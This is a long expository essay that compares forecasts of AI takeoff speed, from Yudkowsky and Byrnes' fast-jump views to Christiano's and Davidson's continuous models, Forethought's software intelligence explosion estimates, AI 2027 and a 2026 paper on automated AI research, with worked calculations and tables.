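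The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1* that a weak version of the new design would come first. Developers would run it on a very large cluster and might combine it with LLMs. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. A simple core also doesn't guarantee quick progress. Greenblatt estimates that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but researchers still took many years to develop them.

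Greenblatt uses the board game Go to estimate the gap between a skilled human and a strongly superhuman AI. He concludes from the results of AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, that crossing this gap would take 30 to 300 times more computation. He thinks progress will be slower in practice, and expects each tenfold increase in computation to add 1.2 standard deviations of human ability around the level of the best humans. If that rate applied to the whole gap, which he puts at 5.5 standard deviations, a developer would need about 38,000 times more computation.

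Byrnes's overhang of 50,000 would cover even that. But if the first working version needed 1,000 times as much computation as the brain, a possibility Greenblatt takes seriously, the remaining overhang would be only 50, enough for the low end of his range for Go but far short of 38,000. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how inefficient the new design would be when it first became useful. Byrnes answers that for takeoff to be slow, some obstacle would have to keep an AI that could already do impressive things below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests the time it takes to make algorithms efficient. LLMs are a precedent for such a delay, and Byrnes has no example of a broadly capable AI that skipped it.

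### The argument from human evolution

One of the main arguments that a modest change in design could produce a large gain comes from evolution. Yudkowsky points out that it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each increase in intelligence required exponentially more evolution than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he reaches roughly the same conclusion in a longer one. Byrnes adds that only humans have built rockets, even though little evolution separates them from chimpanzees.

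Brain size alone doesn't show how much intelligence a larger machine would have. Yudkowsky interprets the growth of human ancestors' brains as evidence that extra brain tissue became more useful for survival over time, presumably because evolution had improved the wiring, the brain's equivalent of better algorithms.

Paul Christiano, who expected a continuous takeoff, replied in 2018 that evolution was not selecting for technological power. A chimpanzee slightly better at science would have gained little from it, so evolution could pass over easy improvements in that ability for millions of years. Once those improvements began to help our ancestors survive, ability could rise quickly. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find the easy improvements early and one by one.

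This reply weakens the argument considerably, because it explains the human jump without implying that AI will make one. But it assumes that developers can find an improvement by looking for it. If Byrnes is right, companies could refine LLMs for years without getting closer to the design he has in mind.

### Many small innovations or a few large ones

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated sudden takeoff in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson objected that progress comes from many small innovations spread across many groups. A project that makes one discovery still depends on thousands made elsewhere, and its rivals can use those too. On this view, no single AI could improve faster than the rest of the world for long.

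Yudkowsky answered that economic history is a poor guide because human brains stayed the same throughout it. People used the gains from agriculture, science and computers to improve almost everything except their own brains. An AI could use its gains to improve its own mind, so its growth should be much faster. This is a good reason to expect faster growth, but competitors could copy the improvements or build self-improving systems of their own, so the growth might not stay within one project.

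A 2025 study by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, bears on Hanson's objection. They began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other published work that the innovations they hadn't tested contributed less than another tenfold. That leaves a factor of at least 220 to explain.

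According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the research group's own summary, most of the gain came from innovations whose benefits grow with computing power. The most important was the Transformer, the design today's LLMs use, which replaced an older type of network in 2017 and 2018.

These findings count against Hanson's view, since a few large innovations mattered more than many small ones. But they don't show a sudden jump. The Transformer's advantage grew over several years because companies had to build the data centres to exploit it. If a comparable discovery were made today, those data centres would already exist, so much of its advantage could appear at once.

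### How often technologies jump

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by two a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a jump substantial above ten years, large above 100, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the break to be convincing.

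They examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one substantial discontinuity, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust ones. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The two AI cases were the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate of AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition program from 2012. Neither had a discontinuity of even ten years.

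About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, but this is an upper limit for technology in general because the researchers started from about 90 suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found 12 with big discontinuities. It assumes that a third of those would pass a more thorough check, which gives a rate of 8%, and suggests that even this may be too high.

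Jumps were also more common in single features of a product than in how well it did its job. AI Impacts found large discontinuities in 11 of 16 measures of product features, such as the size of ships, but in none of six measures that came closer to a product's purpose. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly improve the cost-effectiveness of explosives when they first appeared. An AI's ability in one skill could similarly jump while its overall usefulness rose smoothly.

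For present-day AI, though, a jump could matter a great deal without meeting AI Impacts' threshold of ten years' progress at once. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sudden thousandfold gain equals only three years of progress. The AI workforce in the last section's example needed to grow only 150-fold to match the world's, so it could do that overnight without the jump counting as substantial.

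### What the record of language models shows

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the history of LLMs fits his view better than people think. He estimates that, leaving aside the Transformer, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. His example is nanochat, a small model that costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. He tentatively divides this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware and 8 from better data. If most of the gains came from data and hardware, researchers got close to the best version of the algorithm fairly early, and they might do so again with a new design.

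Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, which would compound to a factor of 16,000 over seven years. Byrnes suspects that the estimate includes some gains twice, but he admits that he has never trained an LLM and that Amodei knows far more about it. He also regards the history of LLMs as fairly weak evidence about other kinds of AI.

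LLMs improved gradually as companies gave them more data and computing power every year, so their progress is weak evidence about a design that would need very little of either. But a new design would now have to compete with strong LLMs, and researchers could use LLMs to help find it or combine the two. For both reasons, a superintelligence is less likely to appear in a world without other powerful AI. However, the success of LLMs has paid for data centres that would let a more efficient design spread quickly.

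Byrnes's prediction about a brain-like design is hard to test in advance, because he expects the design to look unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence, so several more years of smooth progress in LLMs would not refute it. His claim about the limits of LLMs is easier to test. He predicts that they will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, so a single success would show that he had underestimated them.

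## The view that progress is continuous and takes a few years

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano predicted that AI would transform the economy for several years before anyone built a superintelligence. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output, the total value of everything produced in a year, doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output should likewise double over eight years before it doubles over two.

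A takeoff that lasts a few years is slow only compared with one that lasts days or months. World output now takes about 24 years to double, and doubling it in four years would require growth of 19% a year. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, the economy would be 16 times larger after 15 years.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as the ratio of each doubling time to the next. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2, and Davidson counts ratios of 4 or more as fast. World output doubled four times between 1100 and 1913 with ratios between 2 and 3, so it has sped up at Christiano's rate before, though over centuries. The ratios since then have all been below 2. Citing AI Impacts, Davidson gives only one plausible precedent for a ratio above 4, the agricultural revolution. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the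 transition to advanced AI, and put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

### Why weaker AI should come first

Christiano's main argument is that somebody will have very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI. AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year would come before AI that could make it grow by 100%, and he thought the gap was likely to be years. Companies would already be using the weaker system because it would be worth a great deal of money, so a superintelligence would arrive in a world that AI had already changed.

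In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an online discussion, Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will probably come first but denies that its effect must be almost as large as the better one's. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so but still had no practical use. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, relied mostly on existing methods, yet its results broke the earlier trend.

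Yudkowsky also points to thresholds outside the technology. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval still takes months. He expects such obstacles to hold back AI's economic effect until an AI is capable enough to get around them. He thinks a weaker system might also help build its successor before anyone has time to put it to wide use.

Companies have put each generation of language models to work, as Christiano expected, but world output has not come close to doubling in four years. Yudkowsky's objection shows that a weaker system can come first without giving the world years to adjust. How long the world has depends on how quickly developers get from one system to the next.

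World output can also be a misleading measure of that speed. The online essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test, because its share of the economy might stay tiny until just before it became transformative. A commenter on the essay replied with a calculation for AI that can replace people in any job.

Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 units to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about one unit to 100, so the total almost doubled, from about 101 to 200. Ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

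If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces only 12.5 units. By then, total output has grown by 12.5% over the previous four years, so takeoff is fast, even though AI has improved just as smoothly.

### Distance and speed in Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model estimates the length of a takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that could do 20% of them. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run.

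Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year. When AI can readily do 20% of tasks, weighted this way, it could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion, since about half of that pays for labour. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% might reflect a single success such as self-driving vehicles, and that AI might already have transformed the economy by 50%.

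In his model, Davidson assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce this amount. His median guess is 10³⁶ FLOP, a billion times the training run in the worked example about copies. He puts the 20% mark at 10³² FLOP, 10,000 times less than his guess for AGI.

The evidence for four steps is weak, as he says himself, and the individual pieces disagree.

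| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap in tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of AI in 2023 | Training with 300 times more compute would still not reach the 20% mark | Less than 9 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Training compute grew 300-fold between them, and two more improvements as large might cross the gap | About 5 |
| Human brain size | A brain ten times larger might give enough extra intelligence to cross it | 1 to 2 |
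| Difficulty of automating part of a job | AI that can take over part of a job easily may be close to doing all of it | Fewer |
| Length of tasks | Learning month-long tasks may take far more compute than learning ten-second ones | More than 5 |

The brain-size estimate starts from data suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about five IQ points, and extends this to a brain ten times larger, which would add about 120 points. No human data come near that range. Overall, Davidson considers anything from one to eight steps plausible.

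### Crossing the gap without help from AI

Davidson first estimates the speed as if people did all the work. He expects investors to "wake up" to AI's value once it could readily automate about 6% of tasks, and spending to rise faster after that.

Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has produced about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If cumulative spending grows by 25% a year, efficiency grows by about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. The number of operations a dollar buys and world spending on AI chips both double every three years at first. Developers can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. Davidson guesses that this share would triple each year until it reached a limit.

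A quantity that doubles every three years takes about ten years to grow tenfold, so it contributes 0.1 tenfold steps a year. Algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending together contribute about 0.34. The rising share of chips temporarily adds almost 0.5. Davidson's own simplified totals are 0.7 steps a year at first and 0.4 later, when he expects chips to be improving faster. With an average of 0.5,

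4 steps ÷ 0.5 steps per year = 8 years

His full model includes delays and bottlenecks that this calculation ignores, and without any help from AI, it gives about 12 years.

### What automation adds

If AI does half the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half and finish twice as much. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies the output by at least

1 / (1 − x)

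The gain can be larger, because there may be far more AI workers than there were people doing those tasks. However, the tasks that people still do limit the gain. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, even unlimited AI labour could multiply output by at most 1 / (1 − x)³, where x is the fraction of tasks automated. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply output by between 2 and 8.

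The next table uses the lower figure to show how automation could shorten the crossing. It assumes that the automated share rises evenly from 20% to 100% over the four steps, and that everything contributing to effective compute speeds up equally.

| Tenfold step | Average share automated | Pace compared with people alone | Years, if people alone need 8 | Years, if people alone need 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
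| First | 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Second | 50% | 2 times | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Third | 70% | 3.3 times | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Fourth | 90% | 10 times | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Automation makes the crossing 2.5 times faster in both cases. Davidson's full model is more complex but gives a similar speedup, with takeoff falling from 12 years to five. In his model, automation increases economic output, which pays for larger training runs, and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Physical equipment limits the gains in economic output and chip research. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise economic output about sixfold and speed up chip research about a hundredfold. Computing power for experiments similarly limits software research.

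### The simulated results

To see how much his uncertainty about the inputs mattered, Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different values. The median time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years. The transition took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. These figures leave out simulations in which AI could not automate everything by 2100.

The median is lower than five years for two reasons. Davidson rejected combinations of inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development, which reduced the median gap to 3.3 steps. He also allowed that AI research might be easier to automate than other work, in which case AI might be doing most of the research by the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. Measuring from 20% to 100% of research tasks instead gives a median of 4.3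 years.

His personal forecast covers a wider range than his simulations. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and otherwise lengthens takeoff by about 30% to allow for practical delays. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his shorter account of the work, gives takeoff about a 25% chance of lasting less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten.

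The amount of compute needed to train AGI affects the result most, followed by the size of the gap. If AGI needs less compute, the gap can't be as large, and developers are likely to reach the 20% mark while they can still quickly increase the share of the world's chips used in one training run. When Davidson repeated the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

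The next most important input is how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried different settings in the online version of the model. Most changes moved the dates but left a period of explosive progress. That period disappeared when he assumed that extra researchers added very little, when he assumed that the tasks still left to humans delayed almost everything, or when he set every input to its conservative value.

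### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson's estimate of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence depends on how much labour AGIs would add to software research. In one of his examples, which Alexander quotes, 20,000 researchers now need two years to double algorithmic efficiency, or 40,000 researcher-years. If the work has become 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, a doubling would take four million researcher-years. If a company trained its AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months, a tenth of that hardware could run 100 million copies. They would finish the doubling in about two weeks if they could divide the work perfectly, but Davidson estimates it would take them about a month.

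The number of copies depends heavily on the size of the training run. Davidson assumes that each AGI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, 500 times as much as in the worked example about copies. At that rate, the hardware in the example could run only about 12,000 AGIs instead of 5.8 million. He accepts that if training AGI takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP, there might be too few copies to speed up research much. Slow experiments and training runs that last months could also cause delays. He still expects superintelligence within a year, but he made this estimate separately from the simulations, and it has less support than the three-year figure.

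### Uneven skills, slow adoption and an uncertain gap

Davidson ranks all AI systems on a single scale, by the effective compute used to train them. Real systems have uneven skills, and more compute doesn't improve every skill equally. He partly allows for this by counting the tasks AI can do, so AI in his model can be far better than people at some tasks and unable to do others. Because skills are uneven, he gives little weight to a simpler model, based on a single level of intelligence, that predicts a takeoff of six months to two years.

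But in the model, compute alone still determines when AI masters the last tasks. If those tasks only needed more compute than he expected, the delay might be short. In the table above, two extra tenfold steps at 90% automation would add less than five months. The delay could be much longer if the tasks needed a missing type of training data or a new kind of algorithm, and the model includes neither possibility.

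Companies may also be slow to use what AI can do. The model leaves out this delay, which Davidson expects to be shorter in AI research and chip production than in work that involves customers and regulators. Delays could even make the change more sudden. Suppose companies take five years to adopt AI that can do 20% of tasks, but only one year to adopt AI that can do everything, because it needs little adaptation. If the stronger AI arrives three years after the weaker one, the stronger AI's effects will appear first.

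The estimated time depends directly on the size of the gap, which is still a matter of judgment. Under the table's assumptions, each tenfold step adds 0.8 years, so a gap of eight steps takes more than six years. It is also hard to tell when AI has passed the 20% mark, because nobody has a practical way to measure what percentage of cognitive tasks it can perform.

AI took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, Go and draughts, which suggests a large gap. Davidson replies that the range among people paid to play is much narrower than the range from beginner to champion, and that those programs had far less investment and no AI helping to improve them. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show how wide the range is for ordinary work.

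The model also can't represent the sudden jumps that Yudkowsky and Byrnes consider likely. Davidson puts the chance of such a jump around human level at about 6%, counting only jumps worth more than ten years of earlier progress. His three-year estimate therefore applies only if AI keeps improving through more compute and better versions of existing methods.

### What has changed since 2023

Davidson's assumption about investment is now out of date. He expected the "wake-up" in about 2034, but within months Alexander thought that was far too late. Investment in AI has since grown well beyond the tens of billions of dollars a year that Davidson described.

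His assumption about algorithms also looks slow now. To be cautious, he assumed that efficiency had been doubling every two and a half years, although he used about one year when he discussed superintelligence. Amodei estimates that efficiency grows fourfold each year, which Byrnes doubts. That is 0.6 tenfold steps a year, and adding Davidson's figures for cheaper chips and higher spending brings the growth in effective compute to 0.8 steps. At that rate, it would take five years to cross a gap of four steps without AI's help, or two years with the same 2.5-fold acceleration as before.

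Another of Davidson's expectations has held up better. He thought developers could make up for smaller training runs by letting AI think longer, and many current models work this way. He estimated that this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

These changes make Davidson's dates look too late, but their effect on the length of takeoff is less clear. Faster progress in algorithms shortens it, while early investment may lengthen it. Some of his fastest simulations relied on developers suddenly devoting a much larger share of the world's chips to one training run, and with early investment, that increase may already have happened before AI reaches the 20% mark. Davidson estimated that this share could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times from its 2023 level, but only 10 to 100 times from its level in 2030.

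## The view that automated AI research compresses years of progress into about one

Since his 2023 report, Davidson has worked on models of the period between AGI and superintelligence at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. These models start when AI can do all of AI research, and estimate how much AI could then improve through better software alone.

"Software" here means everything except the chips, including the algorithms, the training data and the programs that let an AI use tools. The models hold the stock of chips fixed to isolate the effect of software. A company would probably keep buying chips, which would make progress faster than the models predict.

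### How the loop works

Suppose automated AI researchers find an algorithm that lets each of them run on half as much computing power. The same chips can now run twice as many researchers, who go on to look for the next improvement. They will find it faster than the last one if it takes less than twice as much work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, illustrates this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months there are two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, so progress slows.

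If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The endless series of doublings then adds up to eight months, so progress in the example becomes infinite at that point. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

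### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation use an equation for this process. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. A lower λ means a smaller gain, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

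Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is proportional to the quality of the software. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

The value of r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If r is 0.7, one doubling of software takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, doublings of total research, which multiplies the total by 2.69. Each doubling of software then needs 2.69 times as much work as the previous one. The workforce has only doubled, so the work takes 2.69/2, or 1.35, times as long. In general, if there is no penalty for working in parallel, each doubling takes

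2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

Some improvements make AI more capable instead of cheaper to run. Forethought counts such an improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. One equation can then cover both kinds of progress, but it relies on a conversion that nobody has measured well.

### A worked example

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better. The table shows how long they would take if the first doubling takes one month.

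| r | Each doubling compared with the last, no parallel penalty | Ten doublings, no parallel penalty | Ten doublings, strong parallel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 months | 15 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months | 8.6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months | 5.8 months |

The last column assumes that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 23%, the median assumption of Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. This penalty covers both duplicated work and the shortage of computing power for experiments. It brings every result closer to ten months because changes in the size of the workforce have less effect. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how sharply it does so also depends on the penalty.

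The example also leaves out the time needed to train each new model, and it keeps r constant. There is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, so r must eventually drop to zero. The starting figure of one month is also an assumption, and every result in the table is proportional to it.

### Forethought's estimate of the odds

Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months in early 2025. They thought automated researchers might shorten this to a month or two, or to about one month if gains in ability also counted. Their best guess for r, based on the history of several kinds of software, was between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in those fields had steadily gained computing power, which wouldn't happen with a fixed stock of chips.

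Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60%, assuming that the stock of chips stays fixed once AI can do all AI research and that people don't slow things down. They based this range on their judgment of the evidence as a whole, not on a simulation. They were reluctant to give a number because readers might put too much weight on it.

Progress could be very fast even if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, five doublings take about 300 days and make the software roughly 30 times better. Forethought considers this broadly similar to the yearly improvement of the best AI systems in 2025, including the gains from more and better chips. But this improvement would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

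In a more extreme case, the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. Software would then double about 30 times in the first year, which is five years of progress at the 2025 rate of about six doublings a year. Each doubling would take longer than the last, so the second year would bring only about a year and a half of progress, and the third about one. Research that starts fast enough can therefore fit five years of progress into one without a self-sustaining explosion.

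### Slower loops through chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, adds two feedback loops that work through hardware. In one, AI designs better chips, which run better AI. In the other, AI helps produce more chips. The paper uses the term "AI-technology intelligence explosion" for feedback through both software and chip design, and "full-stack intelligence explosion" when chip production is also part of the feedback.

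These loops could sustain progress after software reached its limits, or start an explosion if software improvements alone had not. They would start more gradually but could eventually become very fast. Davidson and colleagues suggest that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. They also expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because a single company could run it in its own data centres. A full-stack explosion would involve many industries and probably many countries.

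### How large the compression would be

Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled how much progress a software explosion would produce before it ran out. The model starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900 but leaves the number of chips available for experiments unchanged.

Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by another 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15 times. Thinking speed helps more because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. AI researchers' survey answers imply a speed-up of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest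 improvements.

They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. They started from a measured value of 1.4 for image recognition and made several adjustments, some up and some down.

The other important input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate this by comparing AI with human learning. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in a person's first 30 years. They assume that a company trains its automated researchers with 10²⁸ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much. AI could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient just by matching human learning, and they allow for anything from 100 to 1 million times.

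They then estimate how much better than human learning an ideal process could be.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material, at all hours | 3 to 10 times |
| Better study material | 3 to 300 times |
| Avoiding the physical constraints of the brain | 3 to 100 times |
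| Combining the strengths that vary between people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 tenfold steps, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 steps needed to match human learning gives a ceiling of 6 to 16 steps. Effective compute had recently been growing about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress.

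The ceiling is the weakest part of the model. Most of the figures in the table are guesses, and the largest assumes that a rule for training language models also applies to the brain, which may learn differently. Even the low end far exceeds any gain researchers have measured. Davidson and Houlden cite a hundredfold gain in training efficiency over three years, and know of no gain much larger than that over any period.

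They ran many simulations with different values for these inputs. They measured the resulting progress against the recent overall rate, which includes the part that normally comes from chips.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, so their headline estimates are 60% and 20%. A version that allowed for retraining gave almost the same results. Another version, in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, partly because it used higher values for r and the ceiling.

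The one-year results depend mostly on the assumed initial speed-up. In the model, half of recent progress comes from software, so three years of total progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that the initial speed-up is between 2 and 32 times, with each doubling in that range equally likely. This gives a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold, which would be enough for three years of progress in one if the pace then stayed constant. On the same assumption, the chance of ten years in one would be 17%. The full model, which includes the feedback loop, gives almost the same figures.

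One reason is that r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling. In the median case, it drops from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance, and progress slows from then on. The loop has a larger effect on short bursts. Without it, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be 21% instead of 41%, and ten years in four months would be impossible.

Davidson and Houlden also describe what six years of progress might achieve, using rough estimates by Greenblatt. Effective compute would be a million times higher. A company that began with 30,000 expert-level AIs thinking at 30 times human speed could end up with 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed. Those 30 million would do as much thinking as 3.6 billion people, the figure used for the world's workforce in the earlier calculation about copies. By the model's figures,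 the chance of this happening within a year is between 20% and 60%.

### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

The takeoff forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025 gives a specific speed-up for each milestone, meaning how much faster AI research goes than it would if people did all of it.

| Milestone | Assumed speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 25 times |
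| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 times |

For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without help from AI, then divided that time by the speed-up. For example, ten years of human research would take less than five months at 25 times the speed. According to Davidson and Houlden, the median forecast was eight months from the superhuman coder to the SIAR, and another five months to ASI.

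They estimate that this amounts to six years of progress in the first eight months and ten years over all 13 months. Their own model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress, so AI 2027's median forecast is aggressive by their standards but well within their range.

The assumed speed-ups are hard to check. Davidson and Houlden report that when AI 2027 added up specific savings, such as smaller experiments and better choices of what to test, it got a factor of 417 for the SAR, but the forecast used 25. There is even less evidence for the factors of 250 and 2,000 at the higher milestones, which are further from anything researchers have experienced. Assuming that humans alone would need much longer also adds little time to the forecast, because a century of research divided by 1,000 is only five weeks.

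### Coding, research taste and compute in the AI Futures Model

The later AI Futures Model calculates the speed-up from its causes. It treats coding and research taste separately because they help research in different ways.

Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and neither can fully replace the other. If coders are scarce, chips sit idle until somebody writes the next experiment, so automated coders help a lot. Once there are enough coders to keep the chips always in use, adding more makes little difference.

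Research taste determines how much a company learns from each experiment. Suppose automated coding lets the company run three times as many experiments before all its chips are in use. If better taste also makes each experiment four times as valuable, research goes 12 times as fast without any more computing power.

The model adds up this research over time and calculates how much more efficient it makes AI software, with each further gain requiring more research. Better software and larger training runs both raise effective compute, which improves AI's coding and research taste. The model predicts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone by extrapolating from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. It measures AI's research taste against the range among human researchers, and assumes that it rises through that range and beyond as effective compute grows.

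After coding is fully automated, further acceleration has to come mainly from better research taste. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, progress keeps accelerating even with the same chips. Otherwise, the acceleration fades. The chip supply, which is forecast separately, continues to grow, so progress can speed up again later.

The AI Futures Model is more informative than assigning a single speed-up to each milestone, because a reader can see whether coding, research taste or compute is limiting progress. But researchers have much better evidence about coding than about taste. Tests show whether a program works, whereas it may take months to find out whether someone chose the right experiment.

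### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. The 22 authors include Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Several authors work at companies trying to automate AI research. The author list shows how widely experts now take the idea seriously, but most of the paper's evidence comes from earlier studies.

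The paper describes the same loop as Forethought. It estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. Models used about 500,000 tokens per task on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so a company with expert-level AI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

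To estimate how quickly progress would accelerate, they average earlier results for three areas of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from the recent rate of one doubling every four and a half months, and add up nine doublings:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By that time, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. Nine doublings at today's rate would take 40 months, so the average speedup over the whole period is much less than tenfold. The equation predicts infinite progress about two months later, so something it leaves out would have to slow progress down by then.

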